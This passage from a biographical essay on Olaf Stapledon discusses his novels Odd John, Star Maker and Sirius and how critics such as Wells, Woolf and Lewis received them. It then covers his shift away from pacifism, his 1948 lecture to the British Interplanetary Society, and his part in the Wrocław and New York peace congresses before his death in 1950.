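*Odd John* (1935) is about what a superior person would owe to ordinary people. It grew out of stories that Stapledon told his children in the late 1920s. John and other "supernormals" clear an island of normal humans and found a colony there. On the island, the narrator learns that the "awakened spirit" has two purposes, the practical work of "world-building" and "intelligent worship" (quoted in Murray Ewing's *Odd John by Olaf Stapledon*). These are the obligation and ecstasy that Stapledon wrote about in 1929. But the colonists also carry out eugenic experiments on normal people, which the SF Encyclopedia calls proto-Nazi and says spoil any claim to a higher state. When the outside world threatens the island, the colonists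 destroy themselves rather than fight.

In the *Ethics*, Stapledon had raised but distrusted the idea that one uniquely valuable person may be worth many others. John acts on that idea, and the novel leaves open whether he was entitled to.

*Star Maker* (1937) is about minds that join together and what they would find if they could see everything. In the preface, Stapledon called it "remarkably bad" by the standards of the novel, and in fact "no novel at all". An Englishman sitting on a hill at night leaves his body and travels through space. He shares the mind of a man on another planet, and the two travel on together, gathering companions from other worlds until they all form a single mind. They meet bird flocks that each form one intelligence, and a partnership between fish-like and spider-like creatures, one artistic and the other practical. The SF Encyclopedia considers this partnership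 Stapledon's fullest picture of true community, in which neither side absorbs the other. The book covers the entire two-billion-year story of *Last and First Men* in one paragraph.

At the end the cosmic mind meets its creator, the Star Maker. It had hoped to find love, but it finds an artist examining his work, who understands all the suffering in it and does not intervene. In the narrator's words, "Love was not absolute; contemplation was." The narrator is horrified but still worships him.

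Canavan thinks the book "fundamentally depressive", because each wider view only brings a larger failure. In it Stapledon also tests the ecstasy of the *Ethics* more severely than he had before. In 1929 the person admiring the universe despite its defeats was one of its creatures, and might well be one of the defeated, whereas the Star Maker admires a tragedy that he made and others have to live through. Stapledon acknowledges that this admiration is much harder to approve of.

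*Sirius* (1944) is on a smaller scale. A scientist gives a sheepdog human intelligence, and the novel explores how far such a mind can share a life with people when its body is so different. Sirius has a sense of smell that humans can hardly imagine, but no hands. He loves Plaxy, the girl he grows up with, and in the end people kill him. He is in a way the opposite of the Great Brains, who have excellent hands and can love nobody.

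Stapledon gave the pencil draft of *Sirius* to Evelyn Gibson, the lover on whom he had modelled Plaxy. Methuen, his usual publisher, refused the book as "obscene", and the firm that published it still censored a few words, which infuriated him. Crossley found that many students who hated reading the two big chronicles wrote with feeling about *Sirius*, and it is the Stapledon book he himself now most enjoys rereading.

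The other novels matter less. In *Last Men in London* (1932), the source of much of the war testimony, one of the Last Men enters the mind of a young man of that time. *Darkness and the Light* (1942) describes two alternative futures for humanity, a dreadful tyranny and a utopia led by Tibetans. In *The Flames* (1947), creatures that once lived in the sun wake when igneous rock is heated.

### Wells, Woolf and the reviewers

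The first reviews were very favourable. The novelist Hugh Walpole called *Last and First Men* "as original as the solar system", Arnold Bennett praised its author's "tremendous and beautiful imagination", and Winston Churchill, then out of office, also liked it. Virginia Woolf, whose novels Stapledon greatly admired, sent him a fan letter about *Star Maker*. A minority on the left was less impressed. Simon Blumenfeld, in the *Left Review*, put him among the "utopia-mongers" who took no interest in real-world problems. The praise did not lead to high sales.

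So many reviewers mentioned H. G. Wells that Stapledon wrote to him in 1931 to apologise for not acknowledging him, explaining that nobody records "his debt to the air he breathes". Wells replied that it was "all balls" to suggest the book owed anything to his writings, and added, "I wish it did." They wrote to each other for about a dozen years. When Wells tried to class him with either the religious or the socialist zealots, Stapledon drew two cages with himself outside them as a jackdaw, "free but uncertain". In June 1937 Wells complained that Stapledon was "still trying to get a formula for the whole universe", and said he himself had given up trying to "swallow the Whole" years before.

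Rebecca West made the most damaging criticism of Stapledon's style. She wrote that *Darkness and the Light* read like *Paradise Lost* "rewritten by the author of Bradshaw's Railway Guide", a book of train timetables. Philmus thinks this is unfair but accurate, as a good caricature is. Stapledon's books contain partial answers. The narrator of *Last and First Men* compares himself to an airman who can see only the broad features of a continent and must sometimes come down to look at the people. In the preface to *Darkness and the Light*, Stapledon recalled an earlier critic who could not see why such a book had been written, and replied that its aim lay outside "the spot-light of his consciousness". This explains why the books have so few characters, but it does not excuse the prose West complained of, which is at its worst when he hurries through several species in a page. The passages on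 the Great Brains, which he describes more closely, are much better reading.

### Lewis's objection

C. S. Lewis objected to Stapledon's fiction on moral grounds. In a December 1938 letter, printed in A Pilgrim in Narnia's *C.S. Lewis’ 1st SciFi Fan Letters* (2019), he said that *Last and First Men* and an essay by Haldane had spurred him to write *Out of the Silent Planet*. He thought both took space travel seriously and had a "desperately immoral outlook", which he tried to pillory in his villain, Weston, who wants the human race to spread from planet to planet, whatever happens to the inhabitants. Lewis later called the end of *Star Maker* "sheer devil worship", though he always admired Stapledon's powers of invention.

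Weston is a poor portrait of Stapledon. The Fifth Men do commit Weston's crime on Venus, but Stapledon's loyalty to his species was conditional, unlike Weston's. Canavan quotes a lecture in which Stapledon says he is loyal to man only because man is the best thing he knows: "If Martians arrive, and prove better than Man, I put them first."

Stapledon and Lewis still disagreed about values. In his preface, Stapledon says that many of our most cherished ideals would seem "puerile" to more developed minds, and that fiction about the far future should "mould our hearts to entertain new values". A Christian who believes that God has already revealed what is good has good reason to resist that. As for the charge of devil worship, the narrator of *Star Maker* is as appalled by his own worship as Lewis was, but he doesn't argue that it is right.

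### How much science fiction had he read?

Stapledon maintained that he knew almost nothing of science fiction when he wrote *Last and First Men*. Philmus is suspicious of this claim because Stapledon had enjoyed Jules Verne as a boy and knew the novelist S. Fowler Wright. Crossley's list of Stapledon's early reading makes the claim look weaker still, since it includes *Flatland*, *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* and two stories by Wells, one of them *The War of the Worlds*. Stapledon's Martians also invade the Earth, so Wells was probably too generous in denying that Stapledon owed him any debt.

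Wright began printing Stapledon's poems in his magazine in 1923, and in 1924 he published his own romance, *The Amphibians*, set 500,000 years in the future. Clarke, in Times Higher Education, thinks it "inconceivable" that Stapledon did not know of the book. Stapledon very likely did, but Clarke has no evidence that he read it.

The claim is more believable if it refers to the American magazines. According to the SF Encyclopedia, Stapledon was surprised when science fiction fans acclaimed him in the 1940s, and even more surprised when he saw what they usually read. He knew some of the older British and French books, as most educated people of his age did, but apparently nothing about the magazine trade.

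### Who took what from him

Clarke's debt is the best documented. He found *Last and First Men* in Minehead public library in 1931 and wrote a detailed synopsis before returning it. In 1948 he invited Stapledon to lecture. But even this debt can be overstated. Leslie Fiedler wrote that Clarke's *Childhood's End* brought out meanings half hidden in *Odd John*, and Clarke replied that he had "absolutely no idea" of this. In a 1953 letter quoted in A Pilgrim in Narnia's *Love Seeds Over Literature* (2015), Lewis judged Clarke's novel better than any of Stapledon's.

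The physicist Freeman Dyson said he took the idea of the Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to capture its energy, from *Star Maker*, and that "Stapledon sphere" would be a better name. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith read Stapledon at sixteen and said the books "completely blew my mind". Haldane, from whom Stapledon had borrowed a great deal, also became an admirer.

Crossley also sees the influence of *Odd John* in Theodore Sturgeon's *More Than Human*, and calls Doris Lessing's *The Fifth Child* an "unacknowledged ripoff" of it. Lessing acknowledged reading Stapledon when she was young, but the link to *Odd John* is Crossley's guess.

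### The leap from the verse

Nobody has explained how Stapledon came to write these books. In his memoir of 2026 Crossley asks how a man who was still writing "banal neoVictorian verses" in the early 1920s could produce *Last and First Men* by the end of the decade. He somewhat exaggerates the suddenness when he says that Stapledon had written nothing of consequence before he was forty-four. By then Stapledon had published the *Ethics*, so he was well practised in prose and had already worked out most of the ideas. But this doesn't explain how he came to imagine the forty-foot brain or the praying beasts of Neptune. Crossley can only call the change "a miraculous act of transubstantiation", and admits that in twelve years of work on the biography he never discovered what enabled Stapledon to think of such things.

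## Pacifism, war and the peace congresses, 1934–1950

Stapledon campaigned for disarmament and world government in the 1930s. According to the University of Liverpool, he was influenced by the ideas of H. G. Wells. He did most of this work in and around Liverpool, and the London newspapers took almost no notice of it. Crossley mentions speeches at antifascist rallies across the north of England and a running quarrel in the *Liverpool Post* with a right-wing correspondent who signed himself "Ignotus".

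### The peace pledge

Stapledon supported the Peace Pledge Union, which grew out of a campaign by Dick Sheppard, a canon of St Paul's Cathedral and former army chaplain. In October 1934 Sheppard wrote to the *Manchester Guardian* inviting men to send him a postcard renouncing war. According to Spartacus Educational's *Peace Pledge Union*, 2,500 replied within two days and about 30,000 over the next few weeks.

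The pledge ruled out support for any future war, which was stricter than Stapledon's own position. He wrote in 1935 that he had never thought killing wrong in all circumstances. The difference became important when the Spanish Civil War began in July 1936. Supporters of the Spanish Republic could distinguish between wars of conquest and the defence of a democracy. But according to McMaster University's *To renounce war ... and never support or sanction another*, the fighting strengthened orthodox pacifists' views, because they feared that foreign intervention would set off a general war.

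Stapledon wrote the preface to *Star Maker* during the first year of the Spanish Civil War. The Sinister Science (2022) points out that the preface never mentions Spain, though he praises those caught up in the "desperate struggle" against fascism. He also defends his own more distant view, arguing that seeing the crisis against a background of stars might make it more significant. He seems to have felt somewhat uneasy about writing about galaxies while other people fought.

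In 1939 Stapledon published *New Hope for Britain* and *Saints and Revolutionaries*, a short book for a series called "I Believe". In the second book he discusses pacifism in the chapter on saints, and argues that rapid change was altering the nature of belief as well as what people believed. The *Liverpool Daily Post* reviewed it that November, almost three months after Britain entered the war. Stapledon had addressed a meeting of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom as late as August, but he supported the war once it began.

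### Why he gave up pacifism

Stapledon gave his fullest explanation in *The Seven Pillars of Peace* (1944), a pamphlet for the Common Wealth Party, a new left-wing party led by Richard Acland and the novelist J. B. Priestley. He argued that non-violence works only on an opponent who can still be reached. He thought it could convert some hooligans, but probably not those whom "perverts" had organised on a huge scale in an embittered country. He also thought it was useless against men in bombing planes, because they could not see it.

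Stapledon thought that Britain and France might have disarmed unilaterally after the First World War if they had also treated Germany generously. In his view, their harshness produced Nazism, which weak and cynical governments and "a purely abstract and lop-sided pacifism" among the public then allowed to grow. He did not mention that he had been campaigning for disarmament himself.

Stapledon took seriously the argument that war does so much spiritual harm that nothing can justify it. He replied that this might be true but nobody knew that it was, and that ignoring a desperate appeal for help was a worse offence against community than using violence. His reply draws on much the same feeling he had expressed in 1914, when he told Agnes that he was tired of letting other people fight while he dreamed. The pamphlet dates from five years after he changed his mind, so he may have made the change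 seem tidier than it was. But he had less to give up than most pacifists, since he had never objected to every kind of fighting.

During the war Stapledon gave talks to British troops about the future of society. He also spoke for Federal Union, which wanted free peoples to share an elected government for their common affairs. In *The Federal Idea*, Brailsford (1940) presents this as a first step towards democratic world government. Stapledon wanted a world government too, but did not think federations would be enough to keep the peace. He wrote that the Soviet Union, the United States and the British Empire were already federations of a sort and could easily fight one another.

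His other "pillars" therefore included a planned world economy, education for world citizenship, better mental health and a peaceful outlet for the wish to be heroic. He wanted an armaments commission with resident inspectors in every country and an international police force with its own aircraft. No national unit in this force would be larger than about a battalion, and it would pursue the individual politicians, soldiers or industrialists responsible for breaking the law. He based all this on a religious feeling for right human relations, because he expected any merely practical agreement to fail as soon as a powerful group saw an advantage in violence.

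### The jackdaw and the Marxists

The pamphlet is weakest on the Soviet Union, which Stapledon called a federal society organised for the welfare of ordinary citizens. "It works", he wrote, and he recommended it over the United States as a model for the world's economy. He did not mention the famine, the purges or the labour camps.

Stapledon was not a Marxist, though he said he had learned much from Marxists and was not against them. In the jackdaw cartoon he sent to Wells, he stays out of cages labelled "Homo Proletariensis" and "Homo Religiosus", while Wells strides confidently towards utopia. He agreed with Marxists that capitalism caused wars and that economies needed planning, but he objected to their certainty. In the pamphlet he lists them with pacifists and federalists as enthusiasts who had each grasped part of the problem and were inclined to miss the rest. In 1948 he said that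 if belief in God was "a frail invention of the human intellect", so was materialism.

Stapledon could be gloomy. When the radio announced the bombing of Hiroshima, an anxious neighbour telephoned him, and he told her that the bombing might finally unify the world. Crossley reports that when she asked whether he really thought so, he replied, "Yes, but it may be a totalitarian world."

### "Interplanetary Man?"

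Stapledon developed that answer on 9 October 1948 in a lecture to the British Interplanetary Society, a group of spaceflight enthusiasts. Arthur C. Clarke, a member, had talked him into giving it. Stapledon prepared carefully, writing a nine-page outline, two longhand drafts and a 41-page typescript. Clarke says in Times Higher Education that the lecture got wide but usually facetious publicity. The American magazine Time joked that it had "hit an altitude record".

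In *Interplanetary Man?*, Stapledon (1948) assumed that people would reach the planets within a few decades if all went well. He saw three possible futures: quick extinction, a "world-wide totalitarian ant-state" running on atomic power, or a new kind of society that used science wisely. J. B. S. Haldane had suggested that any species that discovers atomic power before it unites is bound to destroy itself. Stapledon thought that the species had to discipline itself to "the true values" as well as unite.

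A chemist in the audience objected to loose talk about destroying the human race. He said that the world's population grew every day by as many people as had died at Nagasaki, and that fissile material was very rare. Stapledon answered that the heavy elements were only a beginning, and that people might later release energy from the light ones, as stars do. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which releases energy this way, four years later.

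Most of the lecture is about how people might use the planets. Stapledon thought the planets were probably uninhabited and that people should improve the Earth first, though he hoped many wild places would survive there because he was "something of a savage". After that, people might give Mars a thicker atmosphere or breed new kinds of human to suit other worlds. A human designed for Jupiter's gravity might need four strong legs, a head set well back to spread the weight, and two or three trunks ending in fingers.

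He then considered three motives for doing any of this. The first was luxury, which he thought would remove people's need for intelligence and eventually their intelligence itself. He told the Society's members that if they were working only towards luxury, they had better "all stop paying" their subscriptions. The second was power for its own sake, and he saw no difference in principle between a species that wanted to leave its mark on the solar system and a boy who sets fire to a heath. He preferred the third, to develop human capacities as fully as possible in the service of the spirit, his old ideal of fuller awareness and creative action.

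Settling the planets would serve this purpose by making people more diverse. Each world would have its own species with its own way of seeing things, and through contact they would all understand more than any could alone. He called this a "commonwealth of worlds", which applied his ideal of personality-in-community to the solar system, and compared it to a marriage between two people who are as unlike as possible but have enough imagination to share each other's interests.

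The scheme requires such different beings to agree on something, and Stapledon was sure that they would. He called it "nonsense" to suppose that any beings at or above the human level could permanently hold quite different values, except through perversion or obsession. He had been much less confident in the *Ethics*, where he allowed that alien minds might be right to condemn our best ideals. The new claim is hard to test, since anyone who disagrees can be dismissed as perverted or not properly awake. He was already this confident in the 1944 pamphlet, so his certainty may have come from the war, when he needed to be able to say that Nazi values were simply wrong.

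Crawford (2012), in *Stapledon's interplanetary man*, judges Stapledon's main conclusions sound but finds him too utopian in making human unity a precondition for exploring space. This is not quite fair, because Stapledon thought unity was necessary for using the planets well but expected a divided mankind to race for them. He asked sadly whether the first flag planted beyond the Earth had to be the Stars and Stripes, as it was twenty-one years later. Clarke thought the Cold War had taken people into space perhaps half a century early.

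Stapledon also applied the marriage comparison to the Cold War. He said that America and Russia each understood an important truth that the other ignored, and that mankind would benefit from the clash if they avoided war and learned from each other. He hoped that Europe, and Britain above all, would bring the two "half-truths" together, since Europe was "relatively adult" while America and Russia were "vigorous adolescents". This view flattered his audience and expected a lot of Britain, which had little power over either side.

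### Wrocław

About six weeks earlier, in late August 1948, he had seen how hard it would be when he spoke at the World Congress of Intellectuals for Peace in Wrocław, Poland. The biologist Julian Huxley, then head of Unesco, was one of the congress's five presidents. The Polish organiser had assured Huxley that it would deal only with cultural matters, but *Intellect at Wroclaw* (Huxley, 1948) describes something quite different.

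The Russian novelist Alexander Fadeyev opened with a long, prepared attack on American imperialism and Western culture, and most of the later speakers agreed with him. Huxley estimated that at least half the speeches were attacks by one side on the other. There was no real discussion. Communists and their sympathisers made up much of the Western delegations, and the few others had not come prepared for a political fight. The final resolution blamed world tension almost entirely on "a handful of self-interested men in America and Europe". Huxley expected the permanent organisation set up by the congress to become a mouthpiece for one side.

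Huxley wrote within days of the congress and was annoyed at having been misled, but he gave the other side some credit. For example, he thought most of the attacks on the American committee investigating "un-American activities" were well justified.

After returning home, Stapledon wrote to the *Manchester Guardian* that, even allowing for the prejudice of the British press, he was "reluctantly forced to believe" that there was "grave evil in the Russian State". He had told his readers four years earlier that the Soviet system worked.

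### The only visa

The following spring he accepted an invitation to the Cultural and Scientific Conference for World Peace, which met from 25 to 27 March 1949 at the Waldorf-Astoria hotel in New York. Harlow Shapley, a Harvard astronomer, chaired the conference.

In a memorandum to President Truman on 14 March, the Secretary of State, Acheson (1949), proposed to admit the official delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Romania, a total of thirteen people. He thought that refusing them would make the United States look intransigent, and that the delegates would "probably defeat their own purposes by their speeches". He planned to turn away private individuals because he saw no national interest in admitting them, and a British novelist was among those kept out.

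The embassy in London nevertheless issued and then revoked visas for five British delegates: Stapledon, the physicist J. D. Bernal, the science writer J. G. Crowther, the actress Patricia Burke and the novelist Louis Golding, who had held his for two hours. It then reinstated only Stapledon's.

Accounts differ by a day on when this happened. Crossley says a blanket order cancelled the western European visas on 22 March and Stapledon got his back on the 23rd. But Papers Past's *Visas Cancelled*, a New Zealand newspaper report sent from London and dated 22 March, says the embassy had revoked the visas "yesterday" and granted Stapledon's "to-day". Papers Past's *U.S. Revocation of Visas for Science Congress* gives the same dates in very similar words, so the two probably count as one source. Even so, the earlier dates are more likely to be right, because a report written on the 22nd could hardly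 describe something that happened on the 23rd.

Golding blamed the delegates' attendance at Wrocław, because embassy staff had asked them whether they had been there and cancelled their visas when they said yes. This cannot be the whole reason, as Stapledon had been there too. Crossley found that State Department officials had discussed the propaganda value of admitting him, and that Truman had approved the visa in a letter initialled "HST". Both newspaper reports quote Stapledon's remark about "grave evil". The officials probably wanted at least one Western delegate and chose the one who had criticised Russia in print.

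Stapledon landed at La Guardia on 24 March, and an immigration officer questioned him for more than two hours before letting him in. FBI agents followed him throughout his ten-day stay, and because of their reports Crossley could document it more fully than any other period of Stapledon's life. He dined with the playwrights Lillian Hellman and Clifford Odets, and *Life* magazine printed a photograph of him with the composer Dmitry Shostakovich. He also spent a happy evening with the Hydra Club, a group of New York science fiction writers.

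### What he said in New York

Demonstrators gathered outside the hotel. Papers Past's *World Peace Congress*, another New Zealand report, puts the crowd at 2,000. The *National Guardian*, a left-wing weekly sympathetic to the conference, reported only "a few score" pickets as the opening dinner began. Inside, the editor Norman Cousins told the diners that the group behind the conference owed its loyalty to a foreign government, and the audience jeered.

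Stapledon spoke about British feeling towards Russia. He said that a "great war leader" then visiting the United States knew little about what the British people were thinking. The audience recognised the reference to Churchill and hissed. Stapledon warned that in another world war the British would not fight the Russians as "whole-heartedly" as they had fought the Germans. He said British workers had admired the new Russia for a decade, and neither hostile newspapers nor the "stupid unfriendly behaviour of the Russian Government" could quickly end that admiration.

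He may have described the mood correctly, but it did not determine policy. Britain's Labour government signed the North Atlantic Treaty on 4 April.

The authorities did not want the visitors to stay. In *Farewell to America*, the Czech delegate Hronek (1949) says that an immigration official knocked at his hotel door two days after the conference with a letter asking about his plans to leave. He adds that the government had banned further meetings. Stapledon still lectured in Newark, Baltimore and Boston.

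### Should he have gone?

The philosopher Sidney Hook had tried and failed to get a place on the programme. In a letter of March 1949, which Hook (1984) later published, he argued that the conference was a repeat of the Wrocław congress. The organisers had not invited the geneticist H. J. Muller, a Nobel Prize winner, but they had invited the Soviet biologist who moved to expel him from the Soviet Academy of Science. Hook also found that the New York conference's sponsors now included all four Americans named to the committee set up at Wrocław, even Shapley, who had declined his place on it. He urged independent people to withdraw from a body that he said served Soviet foreign policy.

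Philmus oversimplifies in treating Hook and Fadeyev as a pair, one acting for Washington from outside the congresses and the other for Moscow from inside. Hook certainly wanted the conference to fail, but he gave names that anyone could check, and Huxley, who had been willing to preside at Wrocław, described the same one-sidedness. Hook went too far, however, in saying that the programme included nobody who had recently criticised Stalin's form of totalitarianism as well as other forms, because Stapledon had done something very like that in the *Manchester Guardian*.

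The October lecture suggests why Stapledon went anyway. If each side had half the truth, somebody had to keep talking to both. He did criticise the Soviet government in front of an audience that jeered at Cousins for doing so. But "stupid" and "unfriendly" are much milder than "grave evil", and his main point, that the British had no heart for a war with Russia, must have pleased the Soviet delegates. Stapledon was probably as independent as he thought he was, but having a critic on the platform helped the organisers answer people like Hook, and he was useful to the State Department as proof that it did not exclude everyone.

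### The last year

Stapledon met the singer Paul Robeson, one of his heroes, in Liverpool in 1949, and chaired a large meeting at St George's Hall on the civil rights of Black Americans. In 1950 he joined the campaign against apartheid. Syracuse University Press, Crossley's publisher, rightly calls him an early protester, since apartheid had been South African government policy for only two years.

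In the late 1940s he had also begun "Letters to the Future", addressed to an imaginary great-grandson in the twenty-first century. He tried to explain his faith to the young man through the example of a sparrow in his garden. The bird is made of the same particles as rocks and stars, but its atoms are "much finer fellows" for being part of it than they would be alone. Without that particular sparrow, he wrote, there would be "a queer hole in the universe". Smith finds the letters more human because Stapledon visibly struggles to say what he means. They are easier to like than the *Ethics*, where he made a similar point about atoms using the example of a man falling off a cliff.

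In the letters, which he never finished, he described his career to the great-grandson as "a texture of good luck and bad management". His fame had passed, but he thought his "very obscurity" might make him a more faithful spokesman for his time than its great figures.

In 1950 he gave a week of lectures in Paris, cancelled a trip to Yugoslavia and went home to Caldy. He died there of a heart attack on 6 September, aged 64. Agnes and their children scattered his ashes on the cliffs above the Dee estuary.
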